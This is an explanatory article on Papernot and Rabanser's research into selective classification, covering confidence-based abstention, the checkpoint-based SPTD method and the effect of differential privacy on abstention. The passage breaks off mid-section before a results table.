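# Nicolas Papernot on selective classification and models that know when to abstain

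## What it means for a classifier to abstain

Selective classification allows a machine-learning model to decline to answer. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "dog". An ordinary classifier gives an answer for every input, however blurred or unfamiliar. A selective classifier adds a rule for when to withhold its answer, so that a human expert or a stronger model can take the case. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute, has worked on the subject since 2022, mostly with Stephan Rabanser, whose doctorate he supervised.

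The natural basis for such a rule is the model's own confidence. Most neural-network classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs into one positive number for each class, with the numbers summing to 1. The largest of these can be close to 1 even when the answer is wrong, though people tend to read it as the probability that the answer is right. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which collects most of this work, lists overconfidence after training on limited or noisy data as a main reason to study abstention.

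### Coverage and selective accuracy

Formally, a selective classifier is a pair (f, g) with a threshold τ. The function f is the classifier, and g gives each input x a score that is meant to be higher when f is more likely to be right. The combined model behaves as follows, with ⊥ standing for "abstain":

(f, g)(x) = f(x) if g(x) ≥ τ, and ⊥ otherwise.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this convention. Some of their other work reverses only the sign, using a score that rises with doubt, so the model predicts when the score is at or below τ.

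Two numbers describe how such a classifier performs on N labelled test examples:

- Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model predicts: the number with g(x) ≥ τ, divided by N.
- Selective accuracy is the share of those accepted inputs that the model labels correctly.

Raising τ lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, raises selective accuracy. Plotting selective accuracy against coverage for every value of τ gives the accuracy–coverage curve, which ends at the model's full-coverage accuracy, the ordinary accuracy of a classifier that never abstains. Older papers plot risk, usually the error rate on accepted inputs, instead of accuracy.

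A user still has to pick a point on the curve. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, a survey of the field, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) distinguish between maximizing coverage at a tolerable error rate and minimizing error at a fixed coverage. For the second, the usual method is to score examples kept out of training, because scores may overfit on the training examples, and set τ at the matching percentile. To answer 80% of inputs, τ goes at the 20th percentile.

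### Why the order of the scores matters

Suppose a classifier labels ten images and gets eight right. Its scores, from highest to lowest, are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.75 accepts eight images and a threshold of 0.90 accepts five. Which images the model got wrong doesn't affect these counts, but it does affect selective accuracy.

If the two errors have the two lowest scores, both thresholds reject them, and every accepted prediction is correct. If the ten scores stay the same but the two errors are instead the images with scores of 0.99 and 0.95, six of the eight accepted predictions are correct at the lower threshold and three of five at the higher one.

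| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy, errors scored lowest | Selective accuracy, errors scored 0.99 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 100% | 60% |

With the bad ordering, selective accuracy falls as the classifier abstains more. Choosing which images to abstain on at random would be better, because selective accuracy would stay at 80% on average at any coverage.

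Only the order of the scores matters here, because any other ten numbers in the same order would allow thresholds that accept exactly the same images. In Rabanser and Papernot's formal description, the score orders the data, and that order determines which inputs remain as coverage falls. The errors-last ordering is the best any score could achieve with this classifier. The two researchers call the distance between that ideal and a real model's curve the selective-classification gap.

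### Calibration is a different property

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) write this condition for a two-class problem as E[Y | f(X) = α] = α for every value α that the model outputs. The term f(X) is the model's confidence that the label Y equals 1. With more classes, a common version compares the model's confidence in the top class with the chance that this class is correct.

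Calibration does not guarantee that confidence scores order inputs in a way that is useful for abstention. Fisch and colleagues note that a model can be calibrated by reporting the overall base rate for every input. In the ten-image example, the model would report a confidence of 0.8 on every image. Its calibration would be exact because eight of the ten predictions are right, but any threshold would accept either all the images or none.

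The same problem appears in a less extreme case. Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 5/6 to six images, five of which it classifies correctly, and 3/4 to the other four, three of which it classifies correctly. It is still perfectly calibrated. Accepting only the more confident group gives 60% coverage and a selective accuracy of 83%, only slightly better than the 80% it gets without abstaining. The errors-last ordering would give 100% at the same coverage.

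Scores can also rank predictions well without being calibrated. Halving every score in the good ranking above ruins its calibration, but halving the thresholds too leaves every decision unchanged. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used this reasoning in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* to defend softmax scores against the complaint that they are not true probabilities, arguing that a coherent ranking is enough for abstention. The same reasoning suggests that merely rescaling a model's confidence will do little to improve abstention, as Rabanser and Papernot later worked out in detail.

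Calibration matters when someone uses the confidence estimate itself. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient whose true risk of lung cancer is 30%. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, but a doctor who knows the risk might choose different care. Their method therefore abstains when the confidence estimate is unreliable, rather than when the answer is likely to be wrong.

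### The methods in competition

Much of the research on selective classification aims to find a better selection function g. Papernot, Rabanser and their co-authors compare their method with six others.

Softmax response, also called maximum softmax probability, uses the largest softmax output as the score. It needs only the classifier's normal output, so it works on any trained classifier with a softmax layer. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *SelectiveNet* (2019), which introduced a rival method, still described it as one of the best certainty measures for a trained network.

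Softmax response is weak at low coverage. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a full-coverage accuracy of 92.9%. It reached 98.7% selective accuracy at 60% coverage and then stopped improving. At 10% coverage it was still at 98.7%, so about 13 in every 1,000 of the highest-scoring images were wrong. Deep ensembles reached 99.8% at 10% coverage. They had the same full-coverage accuracy, so the difference comes from how the two methods order the images by confidence.

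Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on afterwards, runs each input through the network several times with different units switched off, and averages the class probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the variance across the runs instead of the average. Deep ensembles train several networks separately from different random starting points, then apply softmax response to the averaged predictions.

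The other three methods build abstention into training. SelectiveNet has a shared body with three output heads: one predicts the class, one decides whether to accept, and an auxiliary head learns the ordinary task on all inputs. Its loss function, the quantity that training minimises, includes a penalty when coverage drops below a target chosen in advance. Deep Gamblers, from Liu and colleagues in 2019, turns a problem with C classes into one with C + 1, where the extra class stands for abstention. Self-adaptive training, from Huang and colleagues in 2020, also adds a class. It keeps a running average of the model's predictions on each training example and uses the examples that stay uncertain to train the model when to abstain.

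| Method | Changed architecture | Changed loss | Several training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | No | No | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Only if the network lacks dropout | No | No |
| Deep ensembles | No | No | Yes |
| SelectiveNet | Yes | Yes | One for each target coverage |
| Deep Gamblers | Extra output class | Yes | No |
| Self-adaptive training | Extra output class | Yes | No |

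These requirements matter to anyone with a model already in service. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an operator may have lost access to the training data or lack the money to retrain, and that a new loss may interact with an existing custom loss in unknown ways. Their alternative, selective prediction via training dynamics (SPTD), needs only checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers routinely save during training.

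Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, compared the method with all of these except deep ensembles. The 2025 version added deep ensembles but dropped SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Monte Carlo dropout, citing earlier studies that found a strengthened form of self-adaptive training strictly better than all three. That strengthened form ignores its own abstention class when deciding whether to abstain, and instead applies softmax response to the remaining outputs.

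### From character readers to deep networks

The idea of letting a classifier abstain is much older than deep learning. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read printed characters, where worn print and noisy devices made some characters ambiguous. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow treated recognition as a statistical decision problem in which the aim is to minimise the expected loss, or to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate.

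Rabanser gives a simple modern form of the penalty version. A correct answer has a penalty of 0, a wrong one has a penalty of 1, and abstaining has a fixed penalty c. If the most likely class has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the model should answer when 1 − p ≤ c, or p ≥ 1 − c. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.8. This rule requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated, so that predictions given a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Chow avoided this problem by assuming that the underlying probabilities were fully known.

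El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped that assumption. They adopted the name "selective classification", defined the pair (f, g), and studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learner could achieve from a finite sample. They assumed an idealised, noise-free setting where some rule among the learner's candidates labels every input correctly. Their strategy is to keep every candidate that fits the training data and predict only where all of them agree. Since the correct rule is always among those kept, the accepted predictions are never wrong.

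They were surprised by how little this strategy has to reject. With a finite set F of candidates and m training examples, coverage is at least 1 − O(|F| + ln(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ, so the rejected share shrinks in proportion to 1/m. No other strategy that guarantees zero error can cover more. The result does not extend to infinite sets of candidates in general. Even for linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a distribution of inputs on which any learner that guarantees zero error must reject everything. Neural networks trained on noisy data are far from meeting the conditions of the finite-set result.

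Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep networks seven years later, with a more modest guarantee. They started with a trained network and let the user choose a tolerable error rate and a small probability δ of exceeding it. Their algorithm sorts a fresh labelled sample by score and uses binary search to find a suitable threshold. At each step, it computes an upper bound on the true error from the mistakes among the accepted examples. On CIFAR-10, with a network that was 93.5% accurate and δ set to 0.001, a target of 1% error gave 78.6% coverage and a measured error of 0.92%. On ImageNet, a far larger image collection, they could guarantee 2% error at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses.

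Geifman and El-Yaniv also compared two confidence scores, softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout, which performed almost identically on the smaller datasets. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, counting only the top guess, softmax response had 10% error and dropout more than 20%. The error guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample, and Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that a badly skewed score can leave the result far from the target. The framework is still in use. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a paper on abstention in language-model reasoning, traces its foundations to El-Yaniv and Wiener and to Geifman and El-Yaniv's extension of their work.

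### Papernot and Rabanser's papers

Rabanser is first author on all the papers in the series. The first, a May 2022 preprint, proposed the checkpoint method for classification. It had five authors, with Papernot last. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) then studied abstention under differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's record barely changes what training can produce. It appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

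The checkpoint paper took longer to reach its final form. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in February 2025, after it had gained three more authors, from the telecommunications company Ericsson, and extensions to regression and time-series forecasting. The method's name changed from NNTD to SCTD to SPTD.

Two more papers followed in 2025. *Confidential Guardian*, written with four other researchers and presented at the ICML conference, deals with operators who abuse abstention to deny people service. The October paper, by Rabanser and Papernot alone, examines why selective classifiers fall short of the ideal ordering. The *Stephan Rabanser* page on the site of Papernot's lab, CleverHans, lists an earlier draft, a 2024 preprint with the same title and Andy Wei Liu as a third author. Rabanser's thesis, also from 2025, has a chapter on each of the four projects.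 Rabanser has since moved to Princeton University.

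## Deciding when to abstain from the history of training

A neural network is trained through thousands of small updates, but softmax response depends only on the final network. It can give two images the same confidence even if the predicted label for one settled early in training and the label for the other switched back and forth until shortly before the end. SPTD compares the final network's prediction for an input with the predictions of earlier versions. Each earlier version that predicted a different label raises the input's score, and late differences raise it most.

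### How the score works

The method needs T saved checkpoints, f_1 to f_T, where f_T is the finished model. For a new input x, it has five steps:

1. Run x through every checkpoint and note the predicted labels.
2. Set a_t = 1 if checkpoint t predicts a different label from the finished model, and a_t = 0 if the labels match.
3. Give checkpoint t the weight v_t = (t/T)^k, where k is a number that the user chooses, zero or higher.
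4. Add up the weighted disagreements: g(x) = Σ v_t a_t.
5. Predict f_T(x) if g(x) ≤ τ, and abstain otherwise.

None of the steps needs the true label, which is why the method works on new inputs.

If T = 10 and k = 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and so on, up to 0.64 for checkpoint 8 and 0.81 for checkpoint 9. If checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 disagree with the final label on one image, its score is 0.14. If only checkpoints 8 and 9 disagree on another, its score is 1.45. A threshold of 1 accepts the first image and rejects the second, even though the second had fewer disagreements. With k = 0, every disagreement would count equally and the scores would be 3 and 2, so the first image would have the higher score.

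Rabanser and colleagues found that values of k between 1 and 3 generally worked best, although they used 5 on one of their four datasets. Setting k too high hurt accuracy at medium coverage, presumably because it discards information from the middle of training. Most of the useful information comes late, however. When they used only the last tenth of the checkpoints on CIFAR-10, in the 2022 version of the work, the error rate at 90% coverage rose from 1.83% to 1.93%, still well below the 2.78% of softmax response. An operator could therefore keep only the later checkpoints and lose little accuracy, at least on that dataset.

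The researchers also tried tracking the softmax confidence across checkpoints instead of the label, and counting how often the label changed between consecutive checkpoints. Both methods did worse. The researchers argue that confidence is a noisy proxy, and that a change of label is the most direct sign of a possible mistake.

For regression, where the model predicts a number, a_t becomes the distance between checkpoint t's prediction and the final prediction. For time-series forecasting, the method sums this distance over all future time steps. On three regression datasets and several forecasting datasets, SPTD performed about as well as deep ensembles, and better at low coverage.

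### Why late disagreement might signal an error

The first motivation comes from earlier research on example difficulty, which found that networks learn easy training examples early and retain them, while hard examples take longer to settle. Rabanser and colleagues proposed that the same holds for inputs outside the training set.

They illustrate the idea with two clouds of 1,000 points each and a simple linear classifier. When the clouds were far apart, softmax confidence was reliable and the checkpoints agreed almost everywhere. When the clouds overlapped, the classifier still gave high confidence to large regions where the true class was ambiguous. But its decision boundary kept moving between updates, so SPTD gave those regions high scores.

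The second motivation is "forging", a term from a 2022 paper by Anvith Thudi, Papernot and two others. Each training step uses a small batch of examples, and two different batches can produce the same update, so different datasets can yield the same sequence of checkpoints. In that sense, a model has optimized more points than its training set contains. Rabanser and colleagues hypothesize that "optimized = correct (often)", meaning that a model is usually correct on the points it has in effect optimized.

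To use this for abstention, they needed a way to tell whether a new input belongs to the optimized group. The forging paper used a brute-force search for batches that reproduce a training step, but a failed search doesn't prove that an input is outside the group. The SPTD papers instead use a pattern of disagreement that most training points share, and reject inputs that don't fit it. According to Rabanser's thesis, Thudi contributed the connection to forging and the formal statement that follows, and the two developed the resulting scores together.

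### What Lemma 1 bounds

Let e_t be the share of training points on which checkpoint t disagrees with the finished model, and let σ_t² be the variance of that 0-or-1 outcome across the training set. (The papers write the variance as v_t, the same symbol as the weight.) Lemma 1 considers a point x with disagreements a_1 to a_T. It states that the probability that x belongs to the training set is at most the smallest value of

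σ_t² / |a_t − e_t|²

over all checkpoints where a_t differs from e_t.

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which a random quantity with variance σ² falls a distance d or more from its mean with probability at most σ²/d². This limits how often a randomly drawn training point shows a disagreement as unusual as the one observed for x. But the lemma is stated for a different probability, that of x being a training point given that disagreement.

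The two probabilities can be very different. Suppose 1% of training points disagree with the final label at some late checkpoint, and someone draws x from a pool in which half the points are training points. If the other half also disagree 1% of the time, a point that disagrees still has a 50% chance of being a training point. By the lemma, that chance would be at most about 1%. A valid bound would have to account for how many other points there are and how often they disagree.

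Chebyshev's inequality is also unnecessary here. Since a_t is either 0 or 1, the share of training points with a_t = 1 is exactly e_t. The inequality gives only the looser upper bound e_t/(1 − e_t), which is uninformative once e_t reaches one half because it is then at least 1.

The next step has a similar problem. Rabanser and colleagues observe that e_t falls quickly towards zero during training, so they set it to zero throughout and use the variance alone as the bound. But a 0-or-1 quantity whose mean is exactly zero never equals 1, so its variance, e_t(1 − e_t), is also zero. The approximation does little harm, because the variance is almost equal to e_t when e_t is small.

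A simpler form of the abstention rule still holds. Late disagreement is rare among training points, so an input that shows it doesn't look like a training point. The researchers derived two scores from this idea. One depends only on when the last disagreement occurred, which varies a lot between otherwise identical training runs. The other, which SPTD uses, adds up all the disagreements and gives later ones more weight. The sum consistently did better in their tests.

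For the rule to work, wrong predictions must also show late disagreement more often than correct ones. Rabanser and colleagues checked this empirically on all four of their image datasets. On correctly classified points, average disagreement fell towards zero during training, and the curves for training and test points overlapped. On misclassified points, it stayed higher for much longer. These measurements support the method better than the lemma does, and the 2022 paper disclaims any formal guarantee of correctness.

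### Results on four image datasets

The 2025 experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and three harder datasets. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, Food101 has pictures of 101 kinds of dish, and Stanford Cars has photographs of different car models. The researchers repeated each experiment five times, and results varied little between runs. At 90% coverage, the average selective accuracies in percent were:

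| Dataset | No abstention | Softmax response | Self-adaptive training | Deep ensembles | SPTD | SPTD with ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| Food101 | 81.1 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.6 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 83.7 |

At 90% coverage, a classifier answers 9,000 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-100 test set. SPTD makes about 200 fewer errors in its 9,000 answers than softmax response does. The difference between SPTD and deep ensembles is about 18 errors.

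The abstract's claim that the method "beats past state-of-the-art accuracy/utility trade-offs" is too strong for SPTD on its own. At 90% coverage, ensembles were more accurate on three of the four datasets, including CIFAR-10, where they reached 96.8% against SPTD's 96.5%. The body of the paper claims only that the two perform similarly.

The results at lower coverage are also mixed. On Stanford Cars, SPTD was more accurate than ensembles at 70% coverage (93.6% to 92.4%) but less accurate at 10% (98.5% to 99.5%). On CIFAR-10, it was slightly more accurate than ensembles at the lowest coverage levels, and its accuracy at 10% rounds to 100.0%.

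The evidence for SPTD is much stronger against the baselines that need less compute. SPTD beat softmax response on all four datasets at each of the nine coverage levels tested below 100%. It lost to self-adaptive training in only three of those 36 comparisons, each time by 0.2 points or less.

The claim to a new state of the art fits the combined method, which computes the SPTD score for each ensemble member and averages the results. This method came first or tied for first in 34 of the 36 comparisons. Rabanser explains this by treating training as a search through a landscape with several valleys, each containing networks that fit the data about equally well. Checkpoints from one run mostly sample a single valley, whereas separately trained networks can end up in different ones, so combining them captures disagreement both within and between valleys. The explanation is plausible, but it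 relies on treating checkpoints as random samples of the networks that fit the data. The thesis assumes this without proof, and very early checkpoints hardly fit the data at all.

In these experiments, the researchers stopped training early so that all methods had the same full-coverage accuracy. This isolates how well each method orders its predictions, but it hides a practical advantage of ensembles, which usually classify more accurately than a single network. An appendix reports the area under the whole accuracy–coverage curve, which reflects both accuracy and ordering. Ensembles did better than SPTD on this measure on all four datasets. On a version adjusted for accuracy, the two methods tied on two datasets and each did better on one of the other two.

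The researchers also set the thresholds on the test data, as earlier papers had done. When they repeated the SPTD experiment with thresholds set on held-out data, the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. This concern matters less than the first, as long as future inputs resemble the held-out data.

### The first version

The 2022 preprint used an older network, VGG16, and a different score. The score was an average of weights that fell as training went on, rather than a sum of the disagreements, and the method accepted inputs with a high average. On CIFAR-10, with a target error of 1%, the method covered 86.4% of the images, compared with 86.1% for self-adaptive training and 79.1% for softmax response. On ImageNet, with a target error of 10%, it covered 54.4%, compared with 53.7% and 15.2% for the other two methods. The claim in the preprint's conclusion is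 only that the method matches the state of the art.

Averaging can make an image with more disagreements look safer than one with fewer. Suppose two images each have a disagreement at checkpoint 9, and one also has disagreements at checkpoints 1, 2 and 3. The early disagreements raise that image's average, so it looks safer than the other. Summing avoids this problem because an extra disagreement can only increase the doubt.

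### The cost of checkpoints

SPTD moves the expense from training to storage and prediction. The table compares its requirements with those of an ensemble of E networks.

| Method | Training runs | Stored models | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensembles | E | E | E |
| SPTD | 1 | T | T |
| SPTD with ensembles | E | E × T | E × T |

SPTD with ten checkpoints takes as much computation to run as an ensemble of ten models, but needs a tenth of the training. Rabanser and colleagues report that ten checkpoints are enough when the model rejects at most 30% to 50% of inputs, and that 25 to 50 give good results across the full range of coverage.

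The accuracies reported above, however, come from using many more checkpoints. The researchers saved one after every 50 batches and used about 1,600 on each CIFAR dataset, 2,200 on Food101 and 800 on Stanford Cars. The ensembles that SPTD roughly matched had ten members, so SPTD needed 80 to 220 times as many forward passes per image. A ResNet-18 takes up about 45 megabytes of storage, so 1,600 copies need around 70 gigabytes and ten need less than half a gigabyte. The evidence that a few checkpoints suffice is a set of plotted curves, which show little loss of accuracy at high coverage and a clearer loss at low coverage.

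Ties are a likely reason for the loss at low coverage. Every input on which all the checkpoints agree gets a score of zero. With only ten checkpoints, many inputs may fall into this group, and SPTD can't rank them against each other. If they make up half of all inputs, no threshold can bring coverage down to 20% without another rule for choosing among them. More checkpoints give more chances to detect a difference.

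### Where the training history misleads

The 2022 paper describes two ways the underlying hypothesis can fail. A network may settle early on the wrong label, so that its checkpoints agree, the score is low, and the model confidently gives a wrong answer. This lowers selective accuracy. Or the final label may be right even though the checkpoints never settled on it, so the model abstains unnecessarily, which reduces coverage. The first failure is worse for safety because an error shared by every checkpoint has a score of zero, so any threshold that accepts any predictions will accept it.

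Rabanser also describes conditions that weaken the signal. Very large networks, or a learning rate that drops too quickly, can produce nearly identical checkpoints that rarely disagree. Saving more checkpoints or adding a few ensemble members may help. If the training data changes over time, early checkpoints reflect a different task, and their disagreement may be unrelated to uncertainty. The score also needs calibrating before anyone can read it as the probability of error.

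The researchers also tested whether SPTD can detect inputs unlike the training data and inputs that an attacker has altered to fool the model. For the first test, they used photographs of house numbers. The scores partly separated both kinds of input from ordinary test images. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say future work must establish whether the approach is reliable for either purpose. Their attack targeted only the final model, so the test does not cover an attacker who also tries to make the checkpoints agree.

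All these results come from the group that designed the method. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) provides related evidence from outside that group. It finds wrong labels in video datasets by using saved checkpoints to track the loss on each labelled example through training, so unlike SPTD it needs a label to check. On Cholec80, a collection of gallbladder-surgery videos, it detected deliberately introduced labelling errors with a score of 92.0, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The score fell to 89.1 with every second checkpoint and to 85.7 with every tenth. These results support the general idea that intermediate checkpoints hold information missing from the final model, and that using fewer of them reduces performance, but they do not test SPTD's rule for abstaining.

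## What differential privacy does to abstention

SPTD needs only one training run, which is a bigger advantage when the training data are confidential. A trained model can leak information about the records it was trained on, and each additional run on the same records can leak more. In their 2023 paper, Rabanser and colleagues examine how abstention methods and privacy guarantees affect each other.

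### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the output of a randomised algorithm. An algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For a classifier, M is the training procedure, which outputs the trained model. S might be the set of all models that label a certain patient's scan as cancer. Ignoring δ, adding that patient's record to the training data can multiply the probability of getting such a model by at most 2.7 when ε = 1, 20 when ε = 3, and about 1,100 when ε = 7. The δ term allows a small violation of this limit. Rabanser and colleagues set δ to 0.00001 for datasets with tens of thousands of training examples.

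The standard way to train a neural network under this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss, and takes a small step that way. DP-SGD changes each step:

1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient for each example.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit to that limit, so that no example can have a large effect on the step. This is called clipping.
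3. Sum the gradients, add random Gaussian noise in proportion to the clipping limit, divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Every step spends part of a privacy budget. An accounting procedure tracks the spending and gives the ε for the whole run.

### Which methods keep the guarantee

How much privacy budget an abstention method uses depends on two properties of differential privacy, post-processing and composition. Under post-processing, any computation on a private output keeps the same guarantee, provided it doesn't go back to the data. Under composition, several private outputs from the same data leak more together than each does alone. Releasing M models that each have a budget of ε uses a total of roughly √M · ε. In an ensemble of five with a total budget of 1, each member therefore gets about 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 and needs more noise.

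SPTD avoids this problem even though it uses hundreds of models, because the accounting for DP-SGD covers the whole sequence of updates, including every intermediate model. These checkpoints are already part of the private output, so comparing their predictions is post-processing.

| Method | Effect on the privacy budget | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | None | Uses the model's normal output |
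| Deep Gamblers, self-adaptive training | None | DP-SGD works with any loss function |
| Monte Carlo dropout, SPTD | None | Post-processing |
| Deep ensembles | Divided among members | Several runs on the same data |
| SelectiveNet | Divided among target coverages | One run for each target |

An ensemble can avoid dividing the privacy budget if each member trains on a separate part of the data, because each record then affects only one member. Rabanser and colleagues tried this, but each member had only a fifth of the data. These ensembles were less accurate and worse at abstention than the ones that divided the budget.

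### Confident errors on an outlier

To see how privacy affects abstention, the researchers trained linear classifiers on 1,000 points from one class, scattered around the origin, and a single point from the other class about ten units away. They trained one model without privacy and three with it, at ε of 7, 3 and 1. The non-private model classified the outlier correctly. All three private models got it wrong, and their confidence in the wrong class rose as ε fell, so softmax response would be less and less likely to reject the error.

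The definition of privacy gives a reason to expect this. Suppose someone replaced the outlier with another point from the majority class. The model would see only one class and would probably be confident in it everywhere. Say that 99% of training runs would give that class more than 90% confidence at the outlier's position. With ε = 1, putting the outlier back can raise the share of runs with any other result from 1% to at most 2.7%, plus δ, so at least 97% of runs must end with a confident error. With ε = 3, the other results could make up as much as 20% of runs. With ε = 7, the definition rules nothing out, so the error at that level must come from the way DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise.

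This argument applies only to a single record, which is what differential privacy is meant to hide. For a group of ten records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(10ε), or about 22,000 at ε = 1, and the definition no longer forces any error. One outlier also has almost no effect on selective accuracy over a whole test set.

An experiment on real images is closer to practical use. The researchers kept only 1% to 50% of the examples in one class of CIFAR-10 and of FashionMNIST, a set of small grey clothing images. At 1%, CIFAR-10 has about 50 images left in that class. Without privacy, softmax response accepted images from the rare class late, as coverage increased, and accepted correct predictions for that class before wrong ones. Under stricter privacy, accuracy on the rare class fell and the model accepted images from it at all levels of coverage. When the class was very rare, the model often accepted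 wrong predictions first. The researchers tested only softmax response here, so it is unclear whether SPTD would have done better.

### Overconfidence in other private models

Other groups had already found that private training harms calibration. *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics* (2021) reported that DP-SGD worsens calibration and proposed a modified algorithm. In *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested seven image and text tasks at ε = 8. On Food101, private training lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 75.8% but more than quadrupled the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.035 to 0.154. The 2021 algorithm was less accurate and worse calibrated than ordinary DP-SGD on all seven tasks.

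Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on two balanced, overlapping clouds of points. The private model was about as accurate as the non-private one, but its confidence clustered near 0 and 1, so overconfidence can occur without an outlier. Their controlled experiments suggest that clipping is a major cause. This may be because a confident error normally produces a large gradient that corrects the model, and clipping shrinks that gradient.

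None of this shows that private models order their predictions badly, and abstention depends only on that order. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) studied 84 non-private ImageNet classifiers and found that the highly confident ones tended to be better at abstention. In the outlier example, privacy harms abstention only if confidence in the error rises relative to confidence in the correct predictions.

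Zhang and colleagues' remedy has the same limitation. They set aside part of the training data and use it to learn, again with DP-SGD, a single number that divides the network's raw outputs. This uses no extra privacy budget because the two parts of the data don't overlap. This method and a similar one cut calibration error by a factor of 3.1 on average. In a two-class problem, however, dividing the outputs by a constant cannot change how the predictions rank by confidence.

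### A score for models with different accuracy

Measuring the effect on ordering requires a fair comparison between privacy levels. The checkpoint experiments equalised full-coverage accuracy by stopping training early, but doing so here would also change the privacy guarantee. A model trained with ε = 7 is normally more accurate than one trained with ε = 1, so its training would have to stop early. It would then have used much less than its privacy budget of 7, and the two models might end up with similar privacy.

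The problem arises only when comparing private models with each other. A non-private model has no privacy budget, so researchers could stop training it when it reaches a private model's accuracy and then compare the two. Rabanser and colleagues do not report such a test.

Instead, they measured how far each model falls short of the best curve possible at its own accuracy. Rabanser credits this part equally to himself and Thudi. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 inputs correctly. With perfect ordering, it accepts only correct predictions until coverage reaches 80%, so its selective accuracy is 100% up to that point. Beyond it, the model has no correct predictions left to add. At 90% coverage its selective accuracy is 800/900, or 88.9%, and at full coverage it is 80%. In general, for full-coverage accuracy a and coverage c, the perfect-ordering bound is

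- 1 if c ≤ a
- a/c if c > a.

The accuracy-normalised score is the area between this bound and the model's actual accuracy–coverage curve. Perfect ordering gives a score of zero, and higher scores are worse. The area under the bound is a − a ln a, which is 0.979 for a = 0.8. If the area under the model's curve is 0.93, its score is 0.049.

Despite its name, the score depends on accuracy. A selector that accepts inputs at random has selective accuracy a at every coverage, so the area under its curve is a and its score is −a ln a.

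| Full-coverage accuracy | Score of a random selector |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 |
| 90% | 0.095 |
| 80% | 0.179 |
| 50% | 0.347 |

The random selector is equally useless in every row, yet its score more than triples as accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. So a private model could get a worse score than a non-private one simply because it makes more mistakes.

Rabanser's thesis notes that the score is the same as excess AURC, a 2018 measure. Traub, Bungert and colleagues cite several studies showing that this measure does not remove the influence of accuracy (*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, 2024). Cattelan and Silva divide excess AURC by its value for a random selector, so that 0 means perfect ordering and 1 random ordering.

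Traub and colleagues object that even the corrected version puts too much weight on the most confident errors. If 1,000 inputs are ranked by confidence, an error on the most confident one lowers selective accuracy at every coverage and adds about 7,500 times as much to the area as an error on the least confident one. They propose counting accepted errors as a share of all inputs instead, which reduces the ratio to 1,000. The choice could matter for private models because they make confident errors on rare examples, and the original score weights confident errors most heavily.

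All these measures weight every mistake equally unless the user supplies other weights. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that a metric based only on the order of right and wrong answers cannot distinguish two systems whose errors differ in severity. Such a metric can even give a better score to the system that does worse once severity is counted.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Rabanser and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on four image datasets: FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They tested softmax response, self-adaptive training, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, SelectiveNet and SPTD, without differential privacy and with it at ε values of 7, 3 and 1. They repeated every combination with five random seeds. The ensembles had five members and SelectiveNet had five target coverages, so both had to divide their privacy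 budgets.

The table gives the accuracy-normalised scores of the two methods that need no change to training.

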